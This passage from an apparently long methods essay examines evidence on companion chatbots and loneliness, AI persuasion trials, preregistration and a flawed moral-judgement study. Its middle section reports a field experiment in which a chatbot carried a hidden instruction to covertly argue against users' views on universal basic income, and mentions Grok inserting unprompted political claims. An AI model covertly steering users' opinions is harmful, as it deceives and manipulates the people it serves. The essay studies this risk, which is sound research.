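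The link between heavy use and worse outcomes appears in both versions, but random assignment does not rule out confounding here, because participants chose how much to chat. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and 200 of 1,000 participants have a bad month. They score 60 on a loneliness scale at the end of the trial, and everyone else scores 40. The bad month leaves them with more empty evenings, so 150 of the 200 become heavy users, compared with 200 of the other 800. Heavy users then average 48.6 and light users 41.5, a 7-point gap that looks like harm from the chatbot but is caused entirely by the bad months.

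Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not solve this if the bad months began later. Researchers can partly address the problem by following people over time to see which change comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that at each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months.

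The results depended on the measure of loneliness. When measured with a single question, emotional isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The claim that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore better supported than the claim that chatbots make them lonelier, which rests on the single question about isolation.

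Timing alone can't establish cause and effect. A person who loses a job in March might start talking with a chatbot in April and feel most isolated in August. The chatbot use came before the isolation, but the job loss could have caused both. Folk and Dunn accounted for several major life events, such as moving house and breakups, but other events could still have affected the results. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and similar in size in both directions, and advised against calling the pattern a spiral.

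The direction of the correlation varies across other surveys. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study in Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for companionship were less lonely, but among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* reports in its full title that sustained use predicts lower wellbeing. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who did not return, but this correction relies on assumptions about why people left and doesn't address why people used the chatbot.

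To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random. They could send daily reminders to half of the users, or cap half of them at ten minutes, and then compare the groups as assigned. The researchers in the Flourish trial made their main comparison by assigned group and kept people in the analysis however little they used the app. Comparing only the most engaged users with the control group would have reintroduced self-selection.

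### What people expect to feel

Researchers can't hide from participants that they are spending a month with a chatbot, the way a drug trial can hide whether a pill is real. They can hide how one chatbot differs from another, as Kirk and colleagues did with their warm and cold versions, but this is harder when the difference is noticeable. On a 100-point scale of whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants with a memory-equipped AI averaged 84, and those without averaged 33. Participants may still not have known that the researchers were studying memory.

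Expectations matter a great deal here because loneliness and wellbeing scales rely on people reporting how they feel, and a person who expects to feel better may notice the good moments more. In the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, participants predicted how lonely an activity would make them, then reported afterwards how lonely it had made them. Both ratings used a scale from 0 (less lonely) to 100 (more lonely), so 50 would mean no change.

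| Activity | Expected | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a person | 36 | 33 |
| Chatting with the bot | 44 | 34 |
| Watching YouTube | 45 | 37 |
| Doing nothing | 61 | 64 |

People reported effects in the same order as they had predicted them. They may have been good at predicting, or their predictions may have shaped what they felt or reported. The bot helped more than they expected, so they weren't just repeating their predictions. But making those predictions also showed them what the researchers were interested in.

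A fairer trial would give both groups an activity that they believe will help and ask them beforehand how much they expect it to help. If the chatbot group expected more, expectation could explain part of the result. Researchers could also ask a flatmate who doesn't know which group the participant is in whether the participant is seeing more people, or count calls and meetings. Behaviour can differ from what people report. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot had a memory did not report opening up to it more than others did, but the amount of personal information in their messages grew faster over the five days. The message analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

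### What four weeks without an effect can exclude

A finding of "no effect" is more informative when its margin of error is small. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the difference in emotional health between people who used warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD, with a very narrow 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05. By comparison, the companion in the one-session experiment reduced momentary loneliness by about 0.25 SD, five times the largest difference this interval allows.

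A difference of 0.05 SD could still matter across a large population. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 10% of people have emotional health poor enough to need help. If everyone's score worsened by 0.05 SD, that share would rise to about 10.9%, or about 9,000 more people in every million users.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 5% of users got worse by a full SD and the others didn't change, the average would fall by 0.05 SD, which is at the edge of the interval. The trial therefore can't rule out severe harm to nearly one user in twenty. To detect such harm, researchers would need to compare how many people in each group got much worse, or recruit people at higher risk, with safeguards.

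The trial also lasted only four weeks. A loss of 0.05 SD a month would add up to 0.6 SD in a year if it continued at the same rate. Nothing in the trial suggests that it would, but the data can't rule that out, or rule out a benefit that takes longer than a month to appear.

Smaller trials rule out a much narrower range of effects. Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended with 78 people in the chatbot group and 77 in the word-game group. With groups of that size, a simple comparison of final scores has a margin of error of about ±0.32 SD, so Replika could have made people noticeably more or less lonely without producing a significant result. An effect would have to be about 0.45 SD for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial by Fang and colleagues had about 327 people for each type of voice or text, which gives a margin of about ±0.15 SD before any adjustment for first answers.

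The narrow interval from Kirk and colleagues applies to the effect of the AI's warmth, not the effect of using an AI, because everyone in the comparison talked with one every weekday. If daily use had made both groups 0.2 SD lonelier, the difference between them would still have been zero. Measuring the effect of use with the same precision would take a trial of similar size in which a randomly assigned group went without the chatbot.

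## A field experiment in ordinary chatbot use

In the persuasion trials described so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Outside a study, a topic comes up only if the user mentions it or the chatbot raises it unprompted, which may put the user on guard. A company that wanted to influence its users without their noticing would have to be less obvious than the chatbot Grok was in May 2025, when it added claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

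In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well careful persuasion works while people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They also ran a conventional persuasion trial on some of the same people at the end, so both results come from the same sample, issue and questions.

### The platform and the three groups

The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice input and an app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. People who already used another chatbot could ask it to write down their preferences and bring the document to the new platform. During a four-week run-in, the researchers paid participants for weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political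 claim.

In early August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks. The issue was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of UBI. It could add a sentence or two when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it was to leave UBI alone.
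- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Then, as part of the final survey, they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about UBI, had a short chat with the chatbot, and answered the same questions again. In the overt group, the chatbot argued against the participant's view. In the other two groups, the chat was about autumn. The first set of answers measures the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, and the second measures the effect of the overt conversation.

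Regression to the mean would have moved answers in the same direction as the chatbot's arguments, but it cancels out because the researchers scored all three groups by movement away from each person's starting view. Dropout is also a minor concern, since 81% of each group answered the final survey.

### Trust rose before the experiment began

During the run-in, before any participant's chatbot had received the UBI instruction, average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and ratings of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. A company that had launched a transparency feature that month and surveyed its users before and after, without a control group, would probably have credited the feature with the rise.

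Growing familiarity may explain the rise in trust scores, or people who distrusted the platform may have stopped answering. If the scores have an SD of about one point, as some of the platform's other ratings do, the rise was about 0.15 SD, more than four times the effect that eight weeks of covert argument later had on views of UBI.

### A tenfold difference

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
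|---|---|---|
| Effect on views of UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, towards the side argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It passes the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues preregistered, but the two-sided interval touches zero. The weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect. The upper end of the interval matters more for reassurance that the effect is small, and it excludes an average effect much above 0.07 SD. The estimate for the $1,500 payment is less precise and is consistent with a shift of up to 3.7 percentage points, which would decide many elections.

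The overt effect was smaller than in the researchers' Prolific pilot, where a single conversation about UBI moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The voters had already answered a UBI question many times, which may have reduced the measured effect. In survey experiments by Jordan and colleagues, asking the question even once beforehand reduced it by about a fifth. People who take surveys for pay may also respond differently from voters who answered an email.

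### Working out the effect on people who heard the argument

The covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person, and the chatbot raised UBI in only 3.4% of them. After five weeks, a third of the group had come across the topic, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. So, for all three groups, they added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of UBI.

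Some mentions were hedged and were not arguments for the assigned side. Being in the covert group made people who answered the final survey 51 percentage points more likely to have heard the assigned side argued at least once.

Comparing those people directly with the control group would bring back self-selection, since people who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from people who ask it for recipes. The standard solution starts from the effect on everyone assigned to the covert group. If the hidden instruction did nothing to people who never heard the argument, then

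> effect on the whole group = share reached × effect on people reached
>
> 0.034 = 0.51 × effect on people reached

The effect on the people reached is therefore about 0.067 SD. The researchers calculated 0.068 from unrounded numbers, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. If hedged mentions also changed some minds, this figure is a little too high, because it is calculated as if all of the movement came from people who heard a clear argument.

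The rarity of covert argument therefore explains a factor of about two in the difference between the effects. The overt conversation was still about five times as effective as covert argument was among the people who heard it, and the two confidence intervals are far apart.

### What could explain the remaining factor of five

| | Covert argument | Overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the sentences naming UBI | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
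| Time before the final questions | Hours to eight weeks | Minutes |
| Rated as "trying to persuade", compared with the control group | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |

The covert mentions were short. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, one mention would produce about a quarter of the overt effect (54/212 × 0.36), or 0.09 SD, which is close to the 0.068 observed. But the people reached had between two and three such conversations on average. If the effects had added up, the total would have been about 0.25 SD, well above the top of the interval. The effects of brief mentions may not accumulate, or they may fade between conversations. A passing remark may also persuade less per word than an argument that answers a person's objections.

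Velez and colleagues checked whether more exposure to persuasion had a larger effect. They replayed each person's run-in conversations to predict how often the covert chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. People in the top third of predicted opportunities went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

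This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment could not have detected a dose effect of the expected size. The covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034 SD, so one extra conversation should have added about 0.03 SD. The margin of error for a comparison of the top and bottom thirds works out at roughly ±0.09 SD.

Delay probably matters too, because some of the covert group had last heard about UBI weeks before the final survey. Among the 24% of respondents who had a conversation in which UBI could come up in the final 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD after allowing for the share reached. Widening the window to seven days lowered the effect to 0.059 SD.

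The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and they did not randomise who had a recent opening. People who often discuss money had more chances to hear the argument throughout the eight weeks, not just on the last day. Over the whole period, the chatbot raised UBI in only 11% of the conversations with an opening, so many people in this subgroup may have heard nothing about it that day.

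A pilot experiment with the same participants also helps to judge the effect of delay. In the third week of the run-in, the researchers paid all participants to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot. Half had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other half had a balanced one. The one-sided chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and to 0.03 SD by the end of the study, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

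If the overt effect on UBI faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.21 SD after three weeks, still three times the effect on people the covert chatbot reached. Nearly half of those people first encountered the topic in the last three weeks, so delay alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Demand is the hardest explanation to assess. As in other persuasion trials, only the treated group had a final conversation plainly meant to persuade them. Compliance would have to shift answers by about 0.29 SD, or four-fifths of the overt effect, to explain all of the remaining gap. In the economic games of de Quidt and colleagues, the strongest explicit requests moved answers about that far in one direction. Compliance on that scale seems unlikely without a request, but a smaller contribution is quite plausible.

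Random assignment isolates only the part of the gap that comes from people never hearing the argument. Length, delay and demand all differed between the covert and overt conditions, so the experiment can't separate their contributions to the remaining fivefold gap. The social media pilot suggests that a hidden instruction has more effect when people discuss the subject at length, but it concerned a different issue and compared the persuasive chatbot with a balanced one.

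The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, they could not measure how much of the overt effect lasted. A future experiment could test the effect of delay by surveying half of the overt group a few weeks after the conversation instead of minutes after it. It could also test the effect of a brief mention by adding a group whose survey chat is about jobs in general and contains only a short remark on UBI, with the final questions following immediately.

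### Users noticed

Even this restrained chatbot made a slightly worse impression. Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the platform 0.13 SD higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher for bias. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend and to keep using it. In SDs, these effects were about three times as large as the platform's gain in influence. All four results are exploratory, and each only narrowly passes the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple testing (p = 0.049).

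Participants' behavior looks different from what they said. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others, and its trust in the platform was no lower. But the researchers paid participants for ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary customers lack, so we can't tell from the message counts whether unpaid users would have left.

Velez and colleagues argue that this puts a commercial limit on covert influence, because a company that pushes harder is more likely to lose users. They also took 437 opening messages from covert conversations in which the chatbot had raised UBI, and generated a new reply to each under the overt instruction. They scored the original and new replies with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. The overt replies that did not mention UBI scored about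 as well as the covert ones, so openly arguing for UBI seems to have lowered the score.

### Reasons the effect could be smaller or larger elsewhere

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. By comparison, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%. The payments kept people chatting, and the news story and suggested topics steered them towards the economy. The researchers would expect an even smaller effect on a more polarised issue with nobody paid to chat.

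Other features of the experiment reduced the effect. The instruction allowed only a sentence or two, and the software removed closing paragraphs that raised UBI in a forced way. The researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or feed them biased sources. A company could do both for years, with users who had relied on its product for much longer than four weeks. Participants also knew they were in a study, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. In experiments by Orchinik and Rand, a similar general warning noticeably weakened an AI's influence.

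Fewer than one in a thousand of the invited voters signed up, and those who took part were more likely to be Democrats and to vote than registered voters in general. This could bias the results in either direction, because politically engaged people tend to have firmer opinions, but people who agree to try a new chatbot may be more open to what it tells them.

### An old gap between experiments and ordinary life

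Psychologists noticed the same discrepancy long before chatbots. Carl Hovland (1959) observed in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* that experiments often changed the opinions of a third to a half of an audience, while surveys of real campaigns found far less change. One study of the 1940 US presidential election found change in about 5% of voters.

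Hovland did not think either method was wrong. An experiment has a captive audience, while people outside it mostly choose messages they already agree with. Experimenters usually measure opinions straight after the message, while survey researchers often wait weeks. Experimenters also tend to pick issues on which opinions change easily, whereas surveys usually cover deeply held views.

Hovland compared studies of different people and issues. In the UBI experiment, the people, the issue and the questions were the same for both kinds of persuasion, and a tenfold difference remained. Differences in sample and subject matter therefore can't fully explain such gaps.

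Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are survey experiments externally valid?*, compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. Reading the facts in a survey changed people's knowledge and attitudes. The announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole, and some effect on people exposed to news coverage of them, though smaller than in the surveys. The UBI experiment has the same pattern, with a much better way of estimating the effect on the people reached. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) ran laboratory and field versions of a newspaper experiment at the same time and also found larger effects in the laboratory.

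Laboratory results are still some guide to the field. Coppock and Green (2015) reviewed pairs of laboratory and field experiments and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between their results. A rank correlation reflects the order of the effects, not their size, so a survey experiment could correctly identify the more persuasive of two chatbots and still greatly overstate the effect either would have in daily use.

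### The price of getting someone to listen

A field experiment is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried to estimate exposure separately and combine it with survey results. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, build on a distinction by the political scientist John Zaller, who held that a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Persuasion trials measure only acceptance. In simplified form, the number of people a campaign persuades is

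> people persuaded = people targeted × share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

In a survey experiment with 5,198 people, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, each effect was about 5 points. The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms to find out how much it costs to get someone to talk to it.

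| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, ordinary Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The estimate that the chatbot is cheaper depends on treating the two effects differently. The researchers asked 12 experts how large the video's effect would be in the real world. The median guess was 14% of the survey effect, and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest guess for the video and did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median guess, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14% of its survey effect, the chatbot would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded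 voter.

The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people who arrived through Meta were less willing to engage with it than people on Prolific. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that participants may see an AI as more neutral when they encounter it in a scientific study. In the UBI experiment, covert persuasion had just under a tenth of the effect of the overt conversation. That is between the experts' lowest and median guesses, although the experts were estimating something quite different.

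Scale is a bigger obstacle than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a dollar, 73 said at least two things to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

Newer models are better at persuading the people who talk to them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that four models from 2025 raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. If the lasting effect grew in proportion to that advantage, the 57,000 votes would become about 86,000. Doubling the share of people who reply to the advert would add more votes.

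### How often people raise politics

People don't need to be paid to talk to a chatbot they already use, but the chatbot still needs an opportunity to discuss a subject such as politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data from April and May 2026 that Anthropic had released. Politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of US conversations, roughly the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20%.

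Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in late September, elections or voting came up in 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections. By Election Day, the share of Claude conversations about elections or voting had risen to more than 5%, and about 10% touched on politics in any way, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

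A small share of conversations can still reach a large share of people. In the UBI experiment, 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of the covert group. If 0.5% of conversations concern an election, a person who has 65 conversations over two months has about a 28% chance of having at least one about the election. The share of users who have one would be lower if a few enthusiasts account for most of the political conversations.

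*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasion found in studies has not appeared in the real world. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) more cautiously suggests that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than it looks. The UBI experiment supports the more cautious claim. An effect of 0.034 SD was barely detectable in a randomised trial with 2,566 respondents, and nobody could detect it in election results. The lack of visible persuasion is therefore poor evidence that effects of this size do not occur.

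The weeks just before a vote may also differ from the eight weeks that Velez and colleagues studied. Openings are far more common then, and people vote soon after the conversation. Anthropic reports that most people wanted information, but that they were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote on an obscure measure has chosen to raise the topic, may have no firm opinion, and expects a full answer. A chatbot with a hidden instruction would then have many of the overt conversation's advantages without revealing its aim, a situation the UBI experiment did not test.

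## Preregistration, sample quality and the combined record of trials

Velez and colleagues preregistered their field experiment, so readers can check that they did not choose the main comparison because it came out well. That choice matters more than it may seem. Suppose a companion chatbot does nothing at all, and researchers test its effect on loneliness, mood, trust, anxiety and sleep. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, which means a statistically significant result when there is no real effect. If the five outcomes are independent,

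> chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

If researchers test five independent outcomes at p < 0.05 and the AI conversations affect none of them, they have a 23% chance of at least one false positive, perhaps on sleep, that they could write a paper about, even though each test is sound. In practice the outcomes would be correlated, which lowers this chance, but it stays above 5%. If the researchers name loneliness as the main outcome in advance, the chance of a false positive on that outcome is 5%. If they care equally about all five, they can require p < 0.01 for each, which keeps the overall chance just under 5%.

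Analyzing subgroups gives researchers more chances to find an apparent effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tests an AI system that writes "what if" scenarios with people to make distant policy risks feel close. In its first study, the system shifted attitudes more than a vignette did, by 0.25 SD among people who disliked AI and 0.13 SD among people who liked it. This is weak evidence that the system is twice as persuasive with people who dislike AI, because the test of whether liking AI changed the effect gave p = 0.21, and the pattern reversed in the second study (0.42 SD among those who disliked AI and 0.58 SD among those who liked it). The researchers had registered a sample of 300 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 SD. They list their departures from the plan and label the exploratory analyses.

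Which participants researchers exclude can also change a result. If researchers haven't fixed an exclusion rule in advance, they can at least show whether the rule affects the result. Ballot and colleagues reran their main analysis without the people who failed an attention check, and again with several other statistical models.

Preregistration doesn't prevent demand effects, novelty effects, a poor control group or an unrealistic setting, because researchers can preregister a flawed design and follow it exactly. In a preregistered experiment, Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, but preregistering the study doesn't establish which of the two better describes the risk from ordinary chatbots.

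### Checking a paper against its plan

A reader can usually compare a paper with its preregistered plan in a quarter of an hour. The plan should predate the data and name the main outcome, the sample size, the exclusion rules and the statistical test, including whether the test is one-sided. The reader then looks for each of these in the paper. Outcomes that appear only in the plan are as informative as outcomes that appear only in the paper, since the researchers may have dropped them because the results were uninteresting. Costello and colleagues make this comparison easy by stating that every analysis apart from their preregistered regressions is post hoc, meaning that they decided on it afterwards.

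Researchers can change a preregistered plan, so the date of each version matters. The AEA RCT Registry's *History of AEARCTR-0017349* (2025), a typical record from the American Economic Association's register of trials, lists a first version from 1 December 2025 and a second from 10 December, with a link to the changes. Switching the main outcome before data collection is harmless, but switching it after seeing the results defeats the purpose of preregistration.

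Unpublished studies are a harder problem. According to the Bennett Institute's *TrialsTracker*, which monitors whether medical trials comply with a US reporting law, results still routinely go unreported. Outsiders can at least count the missing medical trials. AsPredicted, the registry that Costello and colleagues used, lets researchers keep a plan private indefinitely, so nobody can count how many plans registered there led to no paper.

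Registered reports deal with both problems. Referees review the question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is, provided the researchers follow the plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of ordinary psychology articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may use registered reports for riskier ideas, which could explain some of that gap but probably not all of it.

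### A small study of moral judgement

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is a useful case because its claims are dramatic and its sample is small. The researchers brought 53 people, mostly students, into a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. Each person rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9, spoke with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the event again. They did this for eight events. For four of them, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic such as cats and dogs. Participants rated all eight events once more about two weeks later.

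The abstract reports effects of d = 0.74 to 1.58 immediately and 1.04 to 2.07 after two weeks. If accurate, these would be far larger than the effect of a typical persuasive conversation, which moves people by about 0.36 SD.

The design has several strengths. Each person serves as their own control, which removes differences between people from the comparison. The experimenter didn't understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, so participants could speak without feeling judged. The researchers excluded psychology students, who might have guessed the purpose, and never told participants that the chatbot had a direction. Forty-seven of the 53 participants returned, and the six who didn't had started with nearly the same average rating (6.02, against 6.06 for those who did).

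The effect sizes, however, appear to be a mistake. An effect size for a change within the same people is normally the average change divided by some measure of spread, such as the SD of the change. The published values of d match the SD of the change itself, a number that some statistics software prints beside the effect size. The p-values show this. Among the 26 people whom the chatbot had pushed towards stricter judgements, ratings rose by 1.48 points over two weeks, with a published d of 2.269. If 2.269 is the SD of the change, then

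> t = 1.48 / (2.269 / √26) = 3.3

After the paper's correction for three comparisons, that gives p = 0.008, exactly the published value. A true d of 2.269 would give a t of about 11.6 and a p-value with many zeros after the decimal point. The same check works for the other headline figures, to within rounding. The corrected effect sizes are as follows.

| Direction and time | Average change (points) | Published d | Average change ÷ SD of change |
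|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, immediately | +1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Stricter, two weeks | +1.48 | 2.269 (2.069 in the abstract) | 0.65 |
| More lenient, immediately | −0.39 | 0.735 | 0.54 |
| More lenient, two weeks | −0.53 | 1.038 | 0.51 |

On this reading, the effect did not strengthen over two weeks. The main change was a wider spread in people's answers, as one would expect when they return to a question after that long. The average changes grew slightly, but the immediate and later ratings did not differ significantly in the paper's own test (p > 0.999).

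These are still before-and-after changes. The paper also compares the two kinds of conversation, using an index of how far each rating moved relative to its starting point. It reports d = 0.18 immediately and 0.41 after two weeks, but both seem to contain the same error. Recalculating them from the t statistics gives 0.49 and 0.31.

Even that comparison scores the discussed event and the control events differently. Depending on the first rating, the chatbot pushed up or down, always towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move extreme ratings the same way. The index counts movement towards the middle as success for the event the chatbot discussed, but for the control events it counts any rise as positive and any fall as negative, so regression from high and low ratings largely cancels out. The steady control average that the abstract calls critical therefore can't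 rule out regression to the mean.

The researchers saw this problem and, in their supplement, split the control events by first rating. Immediately after the conversation, ratings of the discussed events had moved reliably more than ratings of control events that started on the same side of the midpoint (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). This is decent evidence of an immediate effect, though demand effects may have contributed.

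To test whether the effect lasted, the supplement compares the immediate ratings with those two weeks later. High-rated control events fell over that time while the discussed ones held steady. This is evidence that the persuasion faded, though the researchers take it as a sign that it lasted. For example, if both sets of events start at 7.5, the discussed ones might drop to 7.0 and stay there, while the control ones remain at 7.5 and then drift to 7.2. The chatbot's effect would then have shrunk from 0.5 points to 0.2. The paper does not compare the first and last ratings for events that started on the same side, which would settle the matter.

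The evidence that participants were unaware of the persuasion is also weak. They rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, but nobody asked them whether a chatbot had tried to change their mind. Everyone had both kinds of conversation, and after a few rounds the difference between debating an event and chatting about cats would have been easy to notice.

The paper mentions no preregistration, so readers can't tell whether the researchers chose the index, or the rule that removed two outliers from it, before seeing the data. Results for a second outcome, how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, were inconsistent. The index showed an effect immediately (p = 0.026) but not two weeks later, while the analysis by direction showed one only at two weeks, and only for strictness. The researchers suggest this is because the chatbot's instructions targeted immorality and not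 punishment. That may be right, but several tests of a weak or absent effect also tend to produce a few scattered significant results.

### Why small studies exaggerate

This suggests that the true moral-judgement effect is smaller than the corrected estimates, though not that it is zero. The difference would not be due to anyone's mistakes.

If the true within-person effect is 0.20 SD, a study of 50 people has a standard error of about 0.14, so only an estimate above roughly 0.28 will be statistically significant. About 29% of such studies will get one, and their estimates will average 0.37, nearly twice the true effect. Studies that correctly estimate the effect at 0.20 will not reach significance. If journals and news sites mostly pick up significant results, readers will mostly see inflated estimates. With 400 people, about 98% of studies would be significant, and their estimates would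 average 0.20.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 published psychology studies and found effects about half as large as the originals on average. Halving is a sensible starting assumption for a replication of the Hong Kong study, and half of that study's corrected two-week effect is about 0.155. To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size in a within-person comparison, researchers would need about 440 participants at the follow-up. They would need to recruit roughly 500 if dropout stayed the same.

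A larger sample would not fix the design. A replication should choose the direction of persuasion at random for each event, whatever the first rating. Regression to the mean would then affect both directions equally and cancel out when the researchers compare them. In the control conversations, the chatbot should discuss the same event even-handedly, so that thinking about the event can't by itself explain the difference. The researchers should preregister one main comparison, from the first rating to the two-week rating, and ask participants directly what they thought each chatbot was trying to do.

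It should also use more events. The researchers picked these eight because people in a pilot survey had rated them near the middle of the scale, which left room for ratings to move in either direction. They include a man telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful and a player who passes only to close friends. Shifting someone's rating of a selfish teammate falls short of changing the "foundational moral values" mentioned in the abstract.

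### What pooled results can and cannot fix

One remedy for small, noisy studies is to combine them. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found no overall difference (g = 0.02). The estimates varied widely, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences rather than sampling error.

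Tadepalli attributes most of that variation to the AI model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, and argues that these factors explain why newer trials with frontier models find AI more persuasive. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the later trials against expert human persuaders. But the meta-analysis supports it only weakly, because none of the three factors was significant on its own and a statistical model with several factors can fit 12 data points fairly easily.

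The researchers also checked for publication bias. Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report larger effects, was significant (p = 0.018), a possible sign that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. A second method, trim-and-fill, estimated that no studies were missing. There were too few studies for either result to be reliable.

*The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pools 273 effects from 56 samples (27,996 people) and finds a small average effect across many kinds of intervention. The AI Trials Observatory (Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, November 2026) pools nine trials of AI conversations and estimates a 0.45 SD reduction in conspiracy beliefs. Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, recommends at least ten studies for tests like Egger's, one more than this estimate includes.

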